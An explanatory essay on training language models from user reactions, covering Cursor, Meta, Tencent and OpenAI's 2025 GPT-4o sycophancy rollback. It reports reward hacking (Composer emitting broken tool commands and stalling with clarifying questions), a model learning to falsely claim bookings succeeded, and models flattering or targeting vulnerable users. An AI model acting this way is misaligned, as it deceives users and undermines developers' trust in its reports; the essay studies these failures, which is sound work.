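A labeler compares two answers to the same prompt, but users' behavior usually concerns a single answer. *The Real, the Better* (Jiang, Yan and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem at the Chinese search company Baidu, which displays a model's answer above its search results. Users may never repeat an unusual query, so Baidu may get only one chance to answer it. Without pairs, developers often train a classifier to predict whether an answer will get a particular reaction, such as a like. But some prompts attract more likes than others whatever the model writes, so the classifier can learn to recognize those prompts instead of good answers. The Bradley-Terry formula avoids this by comparing two answers to the same prompt, so anything that raises both scores equally cancels out.

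Jiang and colleagues separate explicit behavior, such as likes, dislikes and shares, from implicit behavior, such as clicks, time spent reading and switching to a similar query. Explicit behavior is easier to interpret but scarcer. Implicit behavior is often ambiguous, since a reader may linger over an answer because it is interesting or because it is confusing. Follow-up messages are ambiguous too. *UPSHIFT* (2026) notes that a follow-up may take the task a step further rather than correct the last answer, and that people's goals can change mid-conversation.

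Some follow-ups are clear enough to provide a training signal for each word of the original answer. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks for a YES or NO answer, the model adds an explanatory sentence, and the user complains that they asked for only YES or NO. The method recalculates the probability of each word in the original answer as if the model had already seen the complaint. If the complaint lowers a word's probability from 50% to 1%, the natural logarithm of the ratio is −3.9, and training makes that word less likely. The method doesn't need a second answer or a reward model.

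Behavioral data can be static. Baidu collected about 100,000 records, each with a query, an answer and users' reactions, then trained a 13-billion-parameter model on them in two ways. The simpler way used a classifier of user behavior as the reward model. In the other, the model learned to write answers that fit a stated reaction, such as many likes, while a second model learned to tell real records from ones with newly generated answers.

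Baidu's annotators rated answers from the second method about as highly as answers from a model trained on ordinary human comparisons. Using both kinds of data in turn worked better than using comparisons alone. The classifier did less well and lowered the satisfaction ratings. When GPT-4 judged the answers, behavioral data brought no significant benefit, but comparisons brought a large one, and the model trained on them had a 71% win rate over the starting model. The annotators saw no significant difference between the comparison-trained model and the starting model, so the ranking of the methods depended on who judged them.

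### When to show a suggestion

Cursor, a code editor, continually trains its Tab model on users' reactions. The model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. It handles over 400 million requests a day. In many of them, even a perfect model could not know what the programmer will do next, and a wrong suggestion is a distraction. In 2022, GitHub Copilot, a rival product, dealt with this with a separate filter that scored suggestions using 11 features and hid those below 15%. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how Cursor instead trained the Tab model itself to show nothing when it was unlikely to be right.

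In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance is therefore worth 0.15 and one with a 10% chance is worth −0.15, so the best policy shows a suggestion whenever its chance is above 25%. Rewards of 1 − t for an accepted suggestion and −t for a rejected one would set the threshold at t. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model can jump to another part of the code and suggest more there.

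Rewarding a high acceptance rate directly would be a mistake, because the model could achieve one by making only obvious suggestions, such as a closing bracket. With the reward above, the model misses out on an average of 0.15 each time it withholds a suggestion that has a 40% chance of being accepted.

Cursor trains the model with a policy gradient method, which makes each suggestion more or less likely in proportion to its reward:

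change in average reward = average of [reward × gradient of log π(suggestion | code)]

The average on the right side of the formula is over suggestions from the current policy. After an update, the recorded suggestions come from the previous policy, so the formula no longer holds exactly. Cursor therefore releases the updated model to users and collects new reactions before the next step. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours. At 12 to 16 cycles a day, each one covers 25 to 33 million requests, although the model shows no suggestion in many of them. Meta's annotators, by contrast, took over three months to make 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2.

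The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both models served the same requests, users accepted about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but rejected far fewer. If users had previously accepted 30 out of every 100, for example, rejections would have dropped from 70 to about 49. The new model mainly learned to withhold suggestions that users would have rejected. Cursor did not publish a comparison with a model trained once on the same number of logged reactions, which would have shown whether the two-hour cycle was necessary.

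RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* provides open-source software for a similar loop, with an A/B test before each release. *Position* (2026) cites Tab in arguing that any deployed system that receives feedback should keep learning, because a model that developers retrain only occasionally gets worse between updates. The argument depends on the feedback measuring what the developer wants. Acceptance measures this only partly, since a programmer may accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later.

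### Learning from the code that users keep

Tencent's CodeBuddy, another coding assistant, learns from the code that programmers end up with. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records the code before and after the cursor when the model makes a suggestion, then tracks what appears between them. When the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code, the system treats whatever is now in that gap as the answer the model should have given. A language model trims it to the length of a reasonable suggestion, and further checks remove faulty code, passwords and personal information. The assistant then trains to reproduce the result. The final code gives the developer a better suggestion to train on, whereas a rejection shows only that the original was wrong.

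Over five months, the acceptance rate among Tencent's own programmers rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. For users outside the company, it was 25.0% with the earlier model and 37.6% with the new one. The share of code that the assistant wrote rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.3% inside Tencent. If the assistant had made as many suggestions of the same length as before, that share should have risen considerably more, so this model too may have improved partly by suggesting less. About one in eleven of its training examples taught it to suggest nothing.

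Although CodeBuddy's users made about 2.7 million requests a day, the main experiments in the *Echo* paper used a fixed set of 50,000 examples. The paper nevertheless presents these results as a break with static human data. The team kept improving how it extracted and mixed the examples during the five months. The gain therefore supports using programmers' corrections but is not evidence for collecting them continually. The paper acknowledges that what a programmer leaves in the file may be a quick workaround rather than good code.

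### Composer and the gaps in its reward

Cursor has since applied its approach to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explained the method in March 2026 in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Composer had trained mainly in simulated coding environments, which can reproduce a programmer's computer quite faithfully but not the programmer, while real use provides both.

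Cursor begins each cycle with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version of its model. It turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, runs tests to catch serious declines and releases the new version. This takes about five hours, so the model trains on data produced by itself or a nearly identical version. Even with such data, the rewards are noisy and progress requires very large batches.

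In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Responses were also 10.3% faster, which might by itself have improved users' mood. The percentages are probably relative, in which case the changes in edits and follow-ups would be small. For example, if 10% of replies had drawn a dissatisfied follow-up before, 9.7% would now. Cursor doesn't report margins of error or the number of users.

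During training, Composer also learned to exploit two gaps in its reward. One involved the commands it writes to use tools, which must follow a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid command, so a broken command in effect earned zero. On a task that Composer would probably fail, where attempts might earn −0.2 on average, a broken command therefore scored higher than a real attempt, and Composer began to produce them. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as failures. Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, but that value is right for Tab because showing nothing is often the best choice.

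The other gap was that Composer received no penalty for code it had not written. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it started to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Some clarifying questions are useful, but the reward never discouraged asking another one. The share of replies with edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the trend while monitoring that share and changed the reward.

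Jackson and colleagues argue that a model has a harder time cheating with real users than in a simulation, because a user who needs working code will not be satisfied by a trick. This is true only if users' dissatisfaction affects the reward. In both of these cases it did not, and the engineers had to find the fault themselves.

Longer tasks will make each reaction harder to use. Composer currently gets feedback within an hour of most edits, but an agent that works alone for several hours gets one reaction to everything it did. *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, reports 761 million calls to a language model across 13 million sessions in a sample of GitHub Copilot use from June 2026, or about 59 calls per session. If the user is unhappy at the end, developers have to work out which of those calls caused the problem. Cursor's *Composer 2.5*, a post from May 2026, describes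 this as a growing difficulty and proposes text feedback on particular steps.

### Hearts as a reward

Chatbot developers have used emoji reactions and similar signals because conversation has no equivalent of code that a user keeps in the file. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's AI assistant to earn more "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can attach to a message. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the assistant a week or two later.

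Users give a heart to about one message in a thousand. The team took a million examples from the assistant's logs, increased the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a classifier to predict whether a message would receive one. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the classifier's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that Meta had measured in A/B tests. None of those versions had been trained to raise the classifier's score, so the correlation does not show how well the score would predict hearts for a version that had been.

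The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on the classifier's score. In all three, the reward models for helpfulness and safety had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million messages | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
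|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 1,097 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 95% interval for the smaller increase runs from 0.7% to 18.7%. It may be too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, even though one person who likes giving hearts may send dozens of prompts.

Farewells rose because people tend to give a heart as they end a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were therefore twice as likely as average to have received one. The classifier learned this association, and the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye at every turn, even to users who had typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

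Han and colleagues trained the classifier on past reactions, so they combined a static dataset with online sampling. Retraining it on reactions to the new versions might have corrected the mistake, but slowly. At the average rate, 1,000 unwanted farewells would be expected to receive one heart, and at double that rate, two. Telling the two rates apart would take many thousands of messages. The A/B test did not reveal the problem, because the version with the most hearts also had the most farewells. The researchers found the problem by reading the conversations.

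### Fifteen generations of chatbot characters

Nie and colleagues worked on a different Meta product, in which users create characters and chat with them. Their reward models were much less accurate on later batches of comparisons than on their own batches. The team developed 15 versions of the underlying model, seven of them before the public launch in July 2024. The main reward came from the preferences of paid annotators, who judged replies in finished conversations. The paper calls this "static annotation", though new conversations kept arriving from the latest model, so the dataset was not static.

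The team also trained models to predict users' behavior, including whether someone would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. It used two of these predictions to help choose examples for fine-tuning, but decided against using any of them as a reward in reinforcement learning. Users often saved their thumbs-up for the final answer instead of giving it to a clarifying question, so the prediction favored long answers over questions. Using these signals as a reward would have encouraged too few questions, whereas Composer's reward had encouraged too many. Users also gave a thumbs-up at the end of conversations, where flattery is common. Nie and colleagues connect this with the sycophancy in ChatGPT that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. The balance of positive and negative reactions also differed between types of conversation, such as romantic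 role-play and image requests, so a model could predict reactions from the type alone.

Meta tested each of the eight versions after launch in a seven-day A/B test against the version then in use. Breadth is the average share of days, or other intervals in the test period, in which a user was active. Depth is the average amount of activity among users who were active at all. The last two columns show how often a reward model rated the new version's answers above the old one's.

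| Version | Breadth | Depth | Preferred on internal prompts | Preferred on users' prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8, August 2024 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 49.7% | 52.2% |
| V9, September | +1.7%* | +1.4% | 59.4% | 53.6% |
| V10, September | +2.1%* | +3.8%* | 65.8% | 63.7% |
| V11, October | +4.5%* | +18.2%* | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| V12, November | +0.1% | −2.9%* | 43.7% | 70.7% |
| V13, January 2025 | +2.1%* | +19.4%* | 57.3% | 58.8% |
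| V14, February | +8.8%* | +11.2%* | 57.3% | 68.1% |
| V15, March | +0.4% | +5.0%* | 50.3% | 55.7% |

*The 95% interval excludes zero.

According to the paper's summary, seven of the eight versions beat the baseline, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Seven versions improved on each measure, but only six improved on both, and only four of those had statistically clear gains on both. The largest gains in breadth and depth came from different versions.

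Some of the improvement came from image generation rather than from learning preferences. V9 introduced the feature, and Meta separately estimated that it increased breadth by 1.7%, which accounts for all of V9's gain. V10 began adding images without being asked, which the team calls the main reason for V10's result.

V12 is an example of overoptimization in a product. The reward model trained on users' conversations gave it the highest score of any version, but its score on internal prompts fell below 50% and users became less active. The team concluded that V12 had fitted the reward model's errors, and capped the reward model's preference for a new version at 65%, with 60% as the ideal. According to the paper, later versions stayed within this limit, but V14 reached 68.1% on users' prompts and had the largest gain in breadth of any version. V11 had also exceeded 65% without harm. A wide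 gap between the scores on users' prompts and internal prompts looks like a better warning, since it was 27 points for V12 and 11 for V14, but one failure is too little evidence to establish either rule.

Training on a product's own conversations can also reinforce the model's habits, because the prompts contain its earlier replies and language models tend to continue in the style of the prompt. In one experiment, the team removed all emojis before the reward model scored the answers, so they could not affect the reward. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The team therefore began to clean the conversation histories as well as the rewards.

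### What an A/B test can establish

Random assignment makes the two groups of users alike on average, so a difference in behavior larger than chance would produce must come from the difference between the versions. This is a considerable advantage over Meta's reports on Llama, which have no control group. But the result applies only to the two versions, the users and the week in the test. Multiplying the chatbot's eight depth results would give a total gain of about 74%, but this assumes that every gain lasted, and Meta reports no test of V15 against V7. Some of a week's extra activity may come from users' curiosity about a new version.

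Depth is averaged over active users only, so a version can raise it by driving away light users. If one person sends 2 messages in a week and another sends 20, depth is 11. If the first person stops using the product, depth rises to 20 even though total use has fallen. Meta's breadth measure would show this loss, so it helps to read the two together.

None of these trials compares a model trained on continually renewed feedback with one trained on the same amount of feedback collected once. When Cursor or Meta tests a new version against the old one, the new version has usually had more data, more training and other improvements. The closest comparison comes from Meta's chatbot project. Starting from the same model, the team ran reinforcement learning with prompts taken from conversations with either the latest version or earlier ones. Users of the model trained on the latest conversations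 were 10.6% more active by the depth measure and 1.6% by breadth. Recent conversations helped if these differences are larger than chance, but the paper gives no confidence intervals for them. The experiment also varied only the conversations and collected no new judgments of the answers, so it does not measure the value of new judgments.

An A/B test also cannot show whether more engagement is good for people. Someone may send more messages because a conversation is enjoyable, because the first three answers were useless, or because they find it hard to stop. In the trial with hearts, reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The classifier behind that trial was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it tended to score refusals lower even when refusing was right. Code that still exists a week later is a better sign of usefulness, though it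 may contain an unnoticed fault. To measure benefit, a company would have to ask people later whether the assistant had helped them, or check the outcome independently.

### Consent and whose feedback counts

Paid annotators know that their choices will train a model, but users may not have thought about it, and the material they provide can be far more private than an annotator's test questions. Cursor promises in its *Data Use & Privacy Overview* not to train on customers' data if they turn on Privacy Mode. Users choose whether to turn it on when they create an account, and if it is off, the company may store and train on their prompts, code and actions in the editor, according to Martisiute's *Cursor AI Privacy Settings Guide* (2026). Martisiute, who writes for a privacy company, admits to allowing training by accident. Such a setting gives people a real choice, but some may still allow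 training unintentionally.

Opting out also affects what the models learn. Companies with confidential code have the most reason to turn on Privacy Mode, and if many do, Tab and Composer will learn more from hobby projects and small firms than from large organizations. Cursor is exploring versions tailored to particular organizations, which would require training on those organizations' data.

Meta filters its chatbot users' conversations for identifying details before annotators see them or models train on them. This lowers the privacy risk, but a long, intimate conversation can sometimes identify a person without naming them. Online collection makes such cases harder to catch, because each cycle brings in new conversations and leaves little time to inspect them. At Cursor's pace, people could read only a tiny sample before the model trained on the rest.

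Feedback from a product's users mostly reflects the people who use it most and choose to react. Han and colleagues argue that expert annotators' priorities may differ from those of ordinary users, which is a fair criticism of paid labeling. But the people who give hearts are not a random sample of users either, and those who disliked the assistant enough to leave give no further feedback. Unless the developer adjusts the weights, a person who sends a hundred messages a day has far more influence than one who sends a hundred a year. Meta's chatbot team made some adjustments of this kind, limiting each character to 3% of the conversations, reserving at least 10% of the sample for opening exchanges, and balancing regions and languages.

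Balanced prompts did not ensure equal treatment. The chatbot often replied in English to people who wrote in Hindi, partly because the reward model scored English answers higher even for Hindi prompts. Months of reactions from Hindi speakers had not corrected the reward model, and the team had to collect extra comparisons to do so. It reports that failures on a difficult test then fell from 75% to 1.5%, but in the paper's regular measurements the last version still answered about 14% of Hindi prompts in the wrong language, compared with 2% of Spanish prompts.

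## Sycophancy and manipulation learned from human approval

New preference labels can correct a reward model that misjudges what people like, but they help less when people like answers that are bad for them. A sycophantic assistant agrees with users or flatters them at the expense of truth or good advice, and some users reward it for doing so. Another round of feedback may then make the assistant more sycophantic.

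### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on April 27, the company changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm. The next day it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

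OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favor agreeable answers. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, gives the simpler explanation that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

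Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main signal takes one point off a flattering answer and the ratings signal adds two. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the answer loses 0.4 points overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it gains 0.2 points, so the change in weights has made training encourage flattery.

OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test liked the new version. None of the required tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), Hill and Valentino-DeVries of The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. They report that users in the A/B test were also more likely to return to the new version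 daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had already set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy.

Users' ratings and return visits favored the update, but public complaints helped persuade OpenAI to withdraw it within days. The people who complained may not have been the ones who gave the high ratings. Some users may also have enjoyed a flattering answer but objected to an assistant that flatters everyone.

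The restored version dated from late March and was one of the last couple of updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described as too sycophantic. This shows a weakness of testing each version only against the one before it. If both are sycophantic, the test measures only the difference between them, so a slow drift over several updates may never look alarming.

OpenAI promised to treat bad behavior as a reason to block a release even when A/B tests look good, to add tests for sycophancy, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an opt-in early trial phase. GPT-5, released that August, was less validating, and outside researchers found it better at detecting mental health problems, but so much else had changed that the improvement is weak evidence that the new process worked. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told employees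 the safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

OpenAI has not said how old the ratings were or whether it gathered new ones between rounds of training. The incident is good evidence that users' approval can be a harmful reward, but weaker evidence about the effects of collecting it repeatedly.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

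*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested repeated feedback collection with a language model simulating the users. The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. In each round, the current model answered the simulated users, the simulator rated the conversations, and the researchers trained the model on those with especially high or low ratings. The training method, KTO, learns from single answers marked good or bad, so it can use ratings like ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down.

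In the first setting, users wanted support for a harmful desire, such as taking drugs or stealing. In the second, they asked political questions that revealed their own views. In the third, they were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time. In the fourth, they wanted to book a trip, but the assistant's booking tool always failed and they couldn't see the failure. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage the harmful desires and agree with extreme political views. The booking assistant learned to claim that a booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

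At first, every simulated user rewarded such behavior. The team then divided the users who wanted support for harmful desires into two groups. One group, described in background notes as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement, while the other, described as independent, rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were in the vulnerable group, the model learned to encourage that group while advising everyone else properly. It still did so when the notes no longer mentioned gullibility, as long as something else distinguished the two groups.

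The team's method of selecting training examples helps explain how so few users could matter. According to Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, the team took the 10 highest-rated and 10 lowest-rated of 160 conversations in each round. If 2% of users are vulnerable, about three of the 160 conversations involve one. If the team ranks all users' conversations together and those three get top ratings, they make up three of the 10 positive examples.

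The researchers instructed the simulator to reward harmful behavior, so the experiment can't show how often real users would reward it. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority of users could plausibly give such feedback, and that this would be enough for a model to learn the behavior. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues that used feedback from paid human evaluators. In that study, RLHF led models to mislead the evaluators about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct.

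### Larger models and a single batch of feedback

Eshuijs and colleagues adapted three of these settings and used GRPO to train 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half the users were vulnerable, and they measured how much more harmful the models' answers became for these users than for the others. Larger models did less harm when playing a therapist (a rank correlation of −0.84 with size), but more when acting as a general assistant giving advice (+0.81) or discussing politics (+0.72).

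To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the general advice setting step by step. Telling the model that it was a therapist removed the link between model size and harm. The pattern came close to the one in the therapy setting only after they also stated the users' vulnerability explicitly and made the two groups' messages similar in style. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit warning, but they are also better at detecting that a user wants validation and exploiting it.

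Safety training mattered too. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it became about as harmful in the therapy setting as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size did little harm. GRPO can reinforce a harmful answer only if the model writes one, and in this experiment the model had five attempts at each prompt. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that training on a model's own answers preserves some protection that off-policy training bypasses. This favors fresh answers, since a log of other models' conversations may contain harmful replies that a safety-trained model would almost never write. But the protection is hard to verify in advance. Three of the Qwen models began with no measurable difference between the two groups of users, and one of them ended up worse than much smaller models.

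Harm can also appear without repeated rounds. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two 8-billion-parameter models write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. Simulated audiences chose between two versions of each text, and El and Zou then trained the models on the winning versions in a single pass. In 18 of 20 comparisons, the trained models produced more misrepresentation, disinformation, populist rhetoric or encouragement of unsafe behavior than they had before training. The rate of disinformation in social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for one model and fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for the other. Many of the changes were small, such as a rise in misleading sales pitches from 0.9% to 1.4%.

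### The same bias in static comparisons

If people reward agreement when they label a static dataset, a model can learn sycophancy from it without any feedback loop. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in 15,000 of Anthropic's published helpfulness comparisons. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from these features.

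With other features held equal, people preferred answers that matched the user's beliefs, and this was consistently one of the most predictive features. They also preferred truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, so the preference for agreement was modest. The researchers sampled the helpfulness data as a whole, so their analysis doesn't show whether that preference grew in Anthropic's later rounds of data collection.

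Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked at three datasets and asked whether agreement was appropriate, because agreeing with a correct claim is not sycophantic. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| Dataset and judges | All claims | Correct factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
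|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's comparisons: crowdworkers in the role of user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena: visitors to a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment: annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement was therefore harmless, except among the Arena's visitors, who favored agreement most when the user's claim was invalid. A language model graded the answers, and two other graders confirmed the direction of the overall gaps. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on the data, so they can't say how much sycophancy each dataset would produce.

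Even a slight preference can have a large effect once training optimizes against it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze what happens when a user states a false belief and the model can either agree or correct them. If r is the reward model's score and β is the weight of the KL penalty, their result amounts to

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × [average of exp(r/β) for agreeing answers] / [average of exp(r/β) for correcting answers]

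Suppose labelers choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula converts this into a score gap of 0.2. If every agreeing answer has this advantage and the model originally agrees 10% of the time, training at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of agreeing by 7.4, which raises the agreement rate to 45%. At β = 0.05, the rate rises to 86%. Real scores vary between answers, and training gives the most weight to the highest-scoring ones, so a few very persuasive agreeing answers can have the same effect even if corrections score higher on average.

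Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer. For about 30–40% of the prompts, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that corrected the mistake. Choosing the highest-scoring of many sampled answers made the language model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest.

Sharma and colleagues found similarly mixed effects with Claude 2's preference model, which was trained on both human and AI judgments. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 answers reduced two forms of sycophancy, but reinforcement learning increased two. The assistant was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training probably caused some of it.

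### Who judges, what they judge and how often

In ordinary labeling projects, the model has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. When the judge is the user, the conversation contains many clues about them, which is why the model in Williams and colleagues' experiment could treat vulnerable users differently. A static log of users' ratings would contain the same clues. The risk that a model will target particular people therefore comes from having users judge its answers, whether or not the developer keeps collecting their feedback.

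Shapira and colleagues suggest that models will be more sycophantic when trained on the judgments of people who wrote the prompts themselves, because those people may believe the mistakes in their prompts. They do not test this, but the Arena figures are consistent with it. However, Anthropic's crowdworkers also judged replies to their own messages, and they only slightly preferred replies that agreed with invalid moral claims. Whether raters are paid, what instructions they receive, and what topics they discuss may therefore also matter.

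Judging a later outcome helps only if that outcome reveals the harm. Whether users return the next day is a later signal than a thumbs-up, but it also favored OpenAI's failed update. In Williams and colleagues' advice setting, simulated users gave their final ratings after acting on the advice. They had a good experience at first, so the model learned to encourage actions that would hurt them later. The researchers acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic. The assistant can also influence the person judging it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research in which people trusted sycophantic models more and considered them less biased. Users who come to trust a flattering assistant may then rate its next answer more generously.

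Sycophancy can develop without repeated feedback collection, as the frozen reward models and El and Zou's single batch show. More optimization against the same judge can be enough. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with automatic judges whose instructions either emphasized or suppressed values such as supportiveness, drawn from 20 picked as likely to favor agreement. The difference in inappropriate agreement between emphasizing and suppressing these values grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 3.0 after 1,000, although the judges' instructions never changed.

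Repeated collection adds to the problem in two ways. First, agreement compounds if developers replace the reference model after each round, as padding did in the earlier example. With a score gap of 0.2 and β = 0.1, a second round would raise the rate of agreement from 45% to 86%. Second, new rounds let people reward behavior that was rare or absent in the first dataset. If the starting model never lies about a booking, users cannot approve of such a lie, but once later versions begin to lie, each new batch can make these lies more common.

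New human labels can correct sycophancy when the reward model favors it more than people do. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 266 common misconceptions. Claude 2's preference model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a plain correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still favored the agreeing answer 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. More labels from such people could therefore fix the reward model's mistakes on easy misconceptions, but not necessarily on hard ones, where labelers would need better information or more expertise.

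### Fixed data as a check on an online loop

One way to use a fixed, reviewed dataset is to train on it alongside the new feedback, to keep reinforcing behavior that reviewers have approved. Williams and colleagues tried this with Anthropic's comparisons and another safety dataset. Harmful behavior fell only slightly, even when these made up as much as 75% of the training data. The model could probably fit both sources, because the safety data covered other conversations and didn't penalize encouraging one recognizable type of user.

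Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but none of the four versions of the filter they tried worked reliably. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the assistant from learning to lie about successful bookings, but the assistant then learned to discourage users from booking, and the filter often missed this.

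A fixed judge can filter out more sycophantic answers when reviewers know the right answer. Sharma and colleagues told a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions, and kept the one a judge ranked highest. About 75% of the answers chosen by Claude 2's preference model were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. The test involved only selection, so it doesn't show how a model would change over repeated rounds of training.

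Developers could also subtract points for agreeing with a false claim. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that prevents training from increasing such agreement. In the example with a score gap of 0.2, the penalty is 0.2. Applying the penalty requires a detector that can recognize false claims and subtle agreement, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. They did not test the penalty in training, but they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy.

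Fixed data can also serve as a held-out evaluation, which the developer never trains on and runs on every new version. Unlike an A/B test against the previous version, this can reveal gradual drift. But the evaluation has to include the situations in which the model misbehaves. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change in models that had become harmful. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores were the same as before training. Adding safety data even improved some scores while the harmful behavior continued.

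Averages make targeted harm hard to see. If a model gives bad advice to 90% of a vulnerable 2% and to nobody else, only 1.8% of conversations in a representative sample will show a problem. A better test is to give the model the same request with different information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did this with 3,298 fixed prompts and 14 models. Adding a short profile that matched the user in the prompt increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by 0.3 to 21.4 percentage points. Their automatic grader agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 92% of 299 examples. This is good evidence that fixed prompts can reveal differences in how a model treats people, but the researchers did not use them to monitor a model through successive rounds of user feedback.

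Some harms can be detected only by measuring how a model affects people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) therefore had participants in the United States, Britain and India talk with a model about public policy, finance or health. It measured both the model's use of manipulative tactics and changes in the participants' beliefs and behavior. Such a study takes far longer than the few hours between Composer's updates, so a company could run one for major releases but not for every update.

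A check also has to be able to stop a release. OpenAI's testers noticed a problem with GPT-4o before its release, but the company gave more weight to the A/B test. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over this kind of behavior, but its two accounts were published too early to report whether it has blocked any.
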